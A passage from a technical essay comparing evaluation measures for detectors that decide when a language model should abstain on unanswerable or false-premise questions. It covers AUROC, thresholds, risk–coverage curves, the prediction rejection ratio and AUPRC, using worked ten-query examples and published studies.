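They also trained a small neural network on the contributions of the relevant model parts and set its threshold on held-out validation data. On test questions, it had an AUROC of 0.864 and an accuracy of 81.4%, which are 8.2 and 12.2 points higher than for the original score with its threshold at zero. The average FPR fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Both the ranking and the threshold changed, so it isn't clear how much a better threshold alone would have improved accuracy. On two datasets that the network hadn't seen in training, accuracy improved by only 6.9 points.

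Prompting can also move a model's threshold without improving its ranking. Wagner asked Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions instead of answering questions that contained them. Without this instruction, the model challenged no questions. With it, the model challenged 74% of the questions with a false premise, but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner used a probe to choose which 35% of questions should get the instruction, the model challenged 42% of the questions with a false premise and 14% of the sound ones. The probe added information about which questions to challenge that the instruction alone could not provide.

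Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, argued that AUROC can be a poor guide to accuracy in use. Opitz compared 11 methods for detecting whether a generated text is faithful to its source, testing them on each of nine datasets with thresholds set on the other eight. Q², a method based on question answering, ranked third by average AUROC (0.807, against 0.815 for the leader) but first by average accuracy (75.0%, against 74.0%).

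That reversal is small, and the two methods are level once Opitz corrects accuracy for chance agreement. The results for single datasets are more worrying. On SummEval, a set of summaries, two methods with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.67 both had an accuracy of 18.4%. They had probably put every summary in the smaller class. If so, putting every summary in the larger class would have been right 81.6% of the time. The thresholds failed on this dataset because they came from others with different class proportions and score ranges.

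Opitz's data also show that accuracy can be misleading. On another dataset, the word-overlap score BLEU had the lowest AUROC of all 11 methods, 0.493, but the second-highest accuracy, 89.8%. Three other methods had exactly the same accuracy, so all four probably just assigned every text to the larger class. Opitz presents this as a case where AUROC underrates a method, but the low AUROC correctly reflected how poorly BLEU separated the classes.

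When Opitz set each threshold using data from the same dataset, average accuracy rose from 64.0% to 72.3% and agreed better with AUROC. AUROC is therefore an optimistic measure, because it suggests how well a detector could do if someone had suitable data and used it to choose a good threshold.

### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows what users get at each threshold. Coverage is the share of queries the system answers, and risk is the share of those answered queries on which it should have abstained. To draw the curve, the evaluator lets the system answer the query with the lowest score first, then the next lowest, and so on. In the ten-query example:

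| Queries answered | Coverage | Unanswerable ones among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

A product team can use this table, but not AUROC, to decide how many queries the system should answer. If a risk of 15% is acceptable, the system can answer 70% of queries.

Unlike AUROC, the risk–coverage curve depends on the prevalence of unanswerable queries, and at full coverage the risk equals that prevalence. If the test set lists every answerable query ten times, the threshold that gave a risk of 14% now gives one of 1/61, or 1.6%. Curves from test sets with different class proportions are therefore not comparable, and a curve from a balanced test set is a poor guide to risk in a deployment where 5% of queries are unanswerable. With model-relative labels, a more accurate language model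 also gets a lower curve even if its detector is no better, which is useful for choosing a whole system but misleading for comparing detectors.

### The prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) condenses a similar curve into one number. Suppose the ten-query system abstains on the highest-scoring query first, then the next, and so on, and the evaluator plots how many unanswerable queries it would still answer. The count starts at three and reaches zero after six abstentions. With straight lines between the points, the area under this curve is 8.5. Abstaining in random order would give an area of 15 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 4.5. PRR is the improvement over random order as a share of the largest possible improvement:

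(15 − 8.5)/(15 − 4.5) = 13/21, or 0.62.

This is exactly 2 × AUROC − 1, with an AUROC of 17/21, and the same relation holds whenever every query is either answerable or unanswerable. As the threshold moves down through all the queries, TPR averages AUROC over the answerable ones and ½ over the unanswerable ones. Measured in shares of all queries, the improvement over random order is therefore π(1 − π)(AUROC − ½). For a perfect ranking, it is π(1 − π)/2. Dividing the first by the second cancels the prevalence π and gives 2 × AUROC − 1, so in this binary case, this form of PRR adds no information to AUROC.

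In practice, Amit and colleagues found that PRR and AUROC ranked confidence scores almost identically on SALT, their benchmark of generated problems, when they pooled units from all outputs, so they focused their analysis on AUROC. They also cite rank correlations of 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.98 on TriviaQA from other work. SALT's labels record whether part of an answer is correct, not whether a question is answerable, but the algebra is the same for any two classes.

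The correlations fall short of 1 partly because researchers define PRR in more than one way. Some plot accuracy on the queries that the system still answers, which gives extra weight to mistakes among the lowest-scoring queries. Chen and colleagues report AUROC and PRR for several scores, and their PRRs are mostly close to 2 × AUROC − 1 but not equal. With Qwen2.5 14B on GSM8K, the two measures rank two of the scores in opposite orders. A weighted average of the model's probabilities of "Yes", taken across layers and tokens, had an AUROC of 0.668 and a PRR of 0.282. A plain average had a lower AUROC, 0.640, but a higher PRR, 0.323. Evaluators who report PRR should give its formula, because one version always ranks scores as AUROC does and another can reverse that ranking.

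### Separate limits for unanswerable questions and wrong answers

One threshold on one score is not always enough, because a system may need to avoid both unanswerable questions and questions that its model would get wrong. Wagner let the system answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model got wrong. Within those limits, Wagner aimed to keep as many correct answers as possible.

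Under Wagner's rule, the system answers only if a probe's answerability score for the question and the model's confidence in its answer both meet their thresholds. Wagner chose both thresholds on one set of questions and then froze them. He used a second set to calculate an exact binomial upper bound on each error rate, and the rule passed if both bounds were within the limits. The two bounds hold jointly with 90% confidence. Wagner used a third set to measure how many correct answers the rule kept.

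For Llama 3.1 8B, four rules passed:

| Rule | Share of correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| One threshold on answer confidence | 0.31 |
| One threshold on the probe's answerability score | 0.44 |
| Two thresholds | 0.75 |
| One threshold on a trained combination of both scores | 0.81 |

A threshold on confidence alone rejects most of the correct answers when it is strict enough to meet the limits, because confidence barely separates unanswerable questions from wrong answers. The combined score kept slightly more correct answers than the two thresholds did. Wagner argues for two thresholds because each error can be traced to its own score and limit, which matters to someone who has to report the two rates separately.

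The figures come from very few questions. The third set contained only 16 that the model answered correctly, and the four rules kept 5, 7, 12 and 13 of them. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data. The two-threshold rule passed in 68 of them and kept 0.59 of correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the 0.75 came from a fairly lucky split. Neither error rate exceeded its limit on the third set in any of the 68.

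In the main experiment, the two-threshold rule passed for only two of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Wagner writes that it was the only rule to pass for the Qwen model, but the paper's detailed results show that the answerability threshold also passed. The answerability threshold kept 6 of the 17 correct answers, and the two-threshold rule kept 8.

A limit of 50% on wrong answers is also loose. No stricter limit passed, partly because the second set had only about 20 wrongly answered questions per model. By the binomial calculation, if the system answers none of the unanswerable queries in the sample, 19 of them are enough to show with 95% confidence that it answers at most 15% of such queries. A limit of 5% requires 59 queries, and a limit of 1% requires 299. These numbers rise with each unanswerable query the system answers.

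Wagner's results on CREPE, the set of forum questions with false premises, show that a strict limit can force a system to decline most sound questions when AUROC is modest. The probes' AUROCs were about 0.7. When the only requirement was to answer no more than 15% of false-premise questions, a threshold met this requirement for four of the five models, but it let the system answer only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

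## AUROC or the area under the precision-recall curve

Many researchers argue that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) should replace AUROC when the positive class is rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for imbalanced data, describes AUROC as potentially misleading under severe imbalance and AUPRC as more informative. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects the version of a classifier with the highest AUPRC on validation data, because many abnormalities are rare. McDermott and colleagues disagree, arguing that class imbalance is not a general reason to prefer AUPRC. The choice matters for a test set with 50 unanswerable queries and 950 answerable ones, because the two measures can rank the same detectors in opposite orders.

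### Computing AUPRC

The precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR as the threshold falls. Evaluators usually compute the area under it as average precision, which multiplies the precision at each threshold by the rise in TPR from the previous threshold and sums the results. If no two unanswerable queries have the same score, this equals the mean of the precisions at their scores. The table shows the calculation for the ten-query example, first unchanged and then with every answerable query listed ten times.

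| Threshold | Precision, original set | Precision, answerable queries listed ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 2/12 |
| 0.4 | 3/6 | 3/33 |
| **AUPRC** | **0.72** | **0.42** |
| **AUROC** | **0.81** | **0.81** |

AUPRC falls because copying the answerable queries multiplies the needless abstentions by ten and leaves the correct ones as they were.

The chance level of AUPRC also changes with prevalence. A detector that gives every query the same score must abstain on all of them or none, so its AUPRC equals the prevalence, which is 0.30 in the original set and 0.04 in the enlarged one. An AUPRC of 0.42 is therefore good on the enlarged set but would be mediocre on the original. Random scores also have an average AUPRC of about the prevalence on large test sets, but their average is higher on very small ones. For example, it is 0.45 over all orderings of three unanswerable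 and seven answerable queries.

AUPRC also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. In the original example, treating answerable queries as positive and reversing the scores to match gives an AUPRC of 0.92, with a chance level of 0.70, but leaves AUROC unchanged at 17/21.

When a detector produces few distinct scores, the points on its precision-recall curve can be far apart, and joining them with straight lines overstates the area. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the only point between the ends of the curve has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, while the correct interpolation gives 0.031. Average precision avoids this problem because it uses steps instead of sloping lines.

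### Comparing AUPRC across test sets

Two AUPRCs from test sets with different prevalences aren't comparable, and no simple correction makes them so. Richardson and colleagues tried three in their simulations, and none removed the effect of the class ratio. The same corrections fail in the ten-query example, even though the detector and its ROC curve are identical in both columns:

| Correction | Original set | Answerable queries listed ten times |
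|---|---|---|
| Subtract the prevalence | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Divide by the prevalence | 2.4 | 10.2 |
| Rescale so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

Richardson and colleagues explain that the effect of prevalence on AUPRC depends on the shape of the detector's curve, so no single formula can remove it for every detector.

Recalculating every precision from TPR and FPR at one chosen prevalence does work. If 5% of users' queries are unanswerable, the ten-query example has an AUPRC of 0.44. This makes the usual assumption that each class has the same score distribution in deployment as in the test set.

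Model-relative labels make the problem hard to avoid, because each language model then has its own prevalence. The chance-level AUPRC is 0.40 for a detector on a model that gets 40% of questions wrong, but 0.10 on a model that gets 10% wrong. Someone who compared the two by AUPRC could easily mistake the weaker model for the one with the better detector. Positives may not even be rare. Llama 2 7B got about 80% of HotpotQA questions wrong in the experiment by Ni and colleagues, so a detector with constant scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.80.

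### The case for AUPRC

A detector can have a high AUROC but very low precision. Suppose a test set has 100 unanswerable and 9,900 answerable queries, and a detector scores 99 of the answerable queries above every unanswerable one and the other answerable queries below them all. Its AUROC is 0.99, but 99 of its first 100 abstentions would be on answerable queries, and its AUPRC is 0.31. A perfect detector would get 1.00 on both measures, which is only 0.01 higher on AUROC but 0.69 higher on AUPRC.

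Davis and Goadrich (2006) pointed out that when negatives vastly outnumber positives, a large change in the number of false positives barely changes FPR, because FPR divides that number by the number of negatives. Precision changes much more because it compares false positives with true positives. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives much the same reason why researchers seldom use AUROC for retrieval tasks, though it also lists drawbacks of average precision, which is hard to interpret and has a chance level that varies with prevalence. In the companion paper, *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) ask users to describe their problem, including its class imbalance, and choose measures from that description rather than follow a blanket rule.

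Davis and Goadrich also proved that one detector's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is never below the other's. At the same TPR, two detectors catch the same number of unanswerable queries, so the one with the lower FPR has fewer needless abstentions and higher precision. On a single test set, AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two detectors in opposite orders only if their ROC curves cross.

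When the curves cross, the disagreement between AUROC and AUPRC can be extreme. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038. The first ranks over half the positives very high, which affects AUPRC much more than where it ranks the others.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a similar contrast between two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8. The first gave positives scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and negatives scores bunched near 0, so its highest scores went almost entirely to positives. The second gave positives scores bunched near 1 and negatives scores spread evenly, so many negatives scored high as well. AUPRC was higher for the first classifier, both with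 equal classes and with ten negatives per positive. At a threshold that caught half of the 1,000 positives, the second classifier's precision was 76% with equal classes and 24% with ten times as many negatives.

Reversing the scores and swapping the classes turns either of these classifiers into the other. If the other class had been called positive on the balanced data, the second classifier would have had the higher AUPRC. AUPRC gives more weight to performance at the end of the ranking where the chosen positive class belongs, so it doesn't show which classifier is better in general.

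Saito and Rehmsmeier's real data show why that end can matter. They tested five tools for finding microRNA genes, which produce short regulatory molecules, on 13,555 candidates from a worm genome, of which only 111 were known genes. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but its AUPRC was 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106, and could find a quarter of the genes at about 25% precision. A biologist who planned to check a short list in the laboratory would want MiRFinder.

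The same study shows why AUPRC shouldn't be read in isolation. On another test set, RNAmicro had an AUPRC of 0.559, ten times its AUPRC on the worm set, although its AUROC was slightly lower at 0.858. Positives made up 6.9% of that set and 0.8% of the worm set. The negatives also came from a different source, so the two AUPRCs don't show how much of the lower score on the worm set comes from prevalence and how much from harder negatives.

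### What each measure rewards

McDermott and colleagues accept that AUPRC emphasises the top of the ranking but deny that imbalance makes this desirable. Their first theorem pairs the earlier formula for AUROC, 1 minus the average FPR at the unanswerable queries' scores, with a similar one for AUPRC:

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / abstention rate).

AUROC gives every FPR in the average the same weight, while AUPRC divides each FPR by the abstention rate, which is the share of all queries that score at or above the threshold. A false positive therefore counts for more at a threshold that few queries reach. In the ten-query example, the abstention rate is 30% at a threshold of 0.7 and 60% at 0.4, so each false positive counts twice as much at the higher threshold.

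The second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap an unanswerable query with an answerable one directly above it. The ten-query example has two such mistakes:

| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17/21 | 0.72 |
| Swap the queries at 0.8 and 0.7 | 18/21 | 0.83 |
| Swap the queries at 0.5 and 0.4 | 18/21 | 0.76 |

Each swap corrects the order of one pair, so AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the mistake is in the ranking. The upper swap raises AUPRC by 0.11, and the lower one raises it by 0.03. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting a higher-scoring mistake always raises AUPRC more, whatever the class proportions.

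They conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on how people will use the classifier and not on class imbalance. That goes a little too far, because imbalance greatly increases the upper correction's effect on AUPRC relative to the lower one's. In the original example, the upper correction raises AUPRC 3.3 times as much as the lower one. If every answerable query appears ten times and all ten copies move, it raises AUPRC 21 times as much.

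McDermott and colleagues also traced how the case for AUPRC spread. They screened over 1.5 million papers using manual searches and language models, and found 424 that called AUPRC better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommend looking at precision-recall curves for skewed data but don't say the area under them is the better summary.

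### Groups with different prevalences

The third theorem concerns test sets that mix two groups, such as two kinds of query. If the scores are calibrated in one group and unanswerable queries become very rare there, high scores must become rare there too. For example, if 1% of the group's queries are unanswerable, at most 2% can score 0.5 or more. Almost all mistakes near the top of the pooled ranking will then involve the other group, and correcting mistakes near the top raises AUPRC most. A developer who tunes a detector by AUPRC could therefore keep improving it on the group with many unanswerable queries and neglect the group with few.

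McDermott and colleagues illustrated this with two simulated groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%. In one experiment, they repeatedly corrected whichever adjacent mistake raised the chosen measure most. In another, they shuffled nearby scores at random, kept the shuffle that scored best on the chosen measure, and repeated the process 25 times. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups at about the same rate, while choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives. In the shuffling experiment, the other group's AUROC fell when AUPRC was used.

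The first experiment follows almost directly from the theorem, since it always corrects the mistake described in the theorem. The second is a better test, but each group had only 100 cases, so a group with 1% positives had about one positive case. Averaging over 20 simulated datasets helps, though the size of the effect could differ in larger samples.

The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained decision-tree models on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and deaths in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether an advantage for the higher-prevalence group was more strongly associated with a high overall AUPRC than with a high overall AUROC. The association was stronger for AUPRC when the groups' prevalences differed more, but results were mixed when the prevalences were similar.

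Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the difference in prevalence and the size of this effect was 0.905. But the comparisons reuse four datasets, so they aren't independent, and the reported *p*-value of 0.002 probably overstates the evidence. The largest prevalence ratio was about 2.8, compared with 5 in the simulations. Every group had at least 9% positives, so the experiment provides little evidence about classes as rare as 1%.

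### Applying the arguments to abstention

Detectors A and B from the discussion of thresholds both have an AUROC of 0.80. A puts 60% of the unanswerable queries at the very top of the ranking, while B puts 60% of the answerable ones at the very bottom. At 5% prevalence, A has an AUPRC of 0.65 and B has 0.12.

Suppose the system sends queries to a human expert when it abstains, and the expert can take only 30 out of every 1,000. All 30 would be unanswerable with A, but only three or four would be with B. A is the better detector here and has the higher AUPRC, although both have the same AUROC. McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend AUPRC when avoiding false positives is important and fairness between groups isn't a concern.

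Now suppose that answering an unanswerable query could seriously harm someone. If the harm is great enough, B is the better choice, as in the earlier comparison. The unanswerable queries with the lowest scores now matter most. AUPRC is still much higher for A, so an evaluator who relied on it would choose the wrong detector.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for such cases, but it favors neither A nor B, even though B is the better choice. AUPRC does favor B when answerable queries are the positive class, with 0.979 for A and 0.988 for B. Those figures are hard to tell apart because chance is 0.95, so FPR at a high TPR is a clearer measure. When each classifier catches 95% of unanswerable queries, A has an FPR of 0.875 and B has an FPR of 0.38.

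Which end of the ranking matters depends on prevalence as well as on how bad each kind of mistake is, because both determine the critical slope of the ROC curve, below which further abstentions do more harm than good. McDermott and colleagues say that when missed positives are very harmful, a measure should give more weight to mistakes among low scores, regardless of class imbalance. But if 1% of queries are unanswerable and a missed abstention is ten times as bad as a needless one, the critical slope is 9.9, and the curve is usually that steep only near the top of the ranking. The advocates of AUPRC are therefore right that rarity can make high scores more important, although a large enough difference in how bad the two mistakes are can cancel the effect.

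### Choosing between them

Papers from 2026 still disagree about the two measures. *VAE-Inf* cites Saito and Rehmsmeier to support the view that AUPRC is better. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, on detecting early oesophageal cancer, cites McDermott and colleagues for the view that neither measure is always better. It adds that neither measure shows how many false alarms doctors would have to deal with.

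*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both measures for a more specific reason. Its goal is to find as many positives as possible while keeping the share of detections that are false below a limit. AUROC doesn't control that share, and AUPRC measures it at each required TPR instead of setting a limit on it. For abstention, the corresponding measure is the highest TPR that a detector can reach with a precision of, say, 90%.

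The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How well do the scores separate the two classes, whatever their proportions? | AUROC |
| How precise are abstentions on average, over all levels of TPR? | AUPRC at the prevalence expected in deployment |
| If the system can abstain on only 30 queries, how many will be unanswerable? | Precision among the 30 highest scores |
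| How many needless abstentions does it take to catch nearly every unanswerable query? | FPR at a TPR of 0.95, multiplied by the number of answerable queries |

AUROC is the better default for comparing detectors with no particular use in mind, because its value doesn't depend on an arbitrary class mix or on the choice of positive class. Computing AUPRC from the same scores takes little extra work, and if the two metrics rank two detectors differently, their ROC curves cross. Readers can interpret the AUPRC only if the evaluator also reports the prevalence and says which class is positive.
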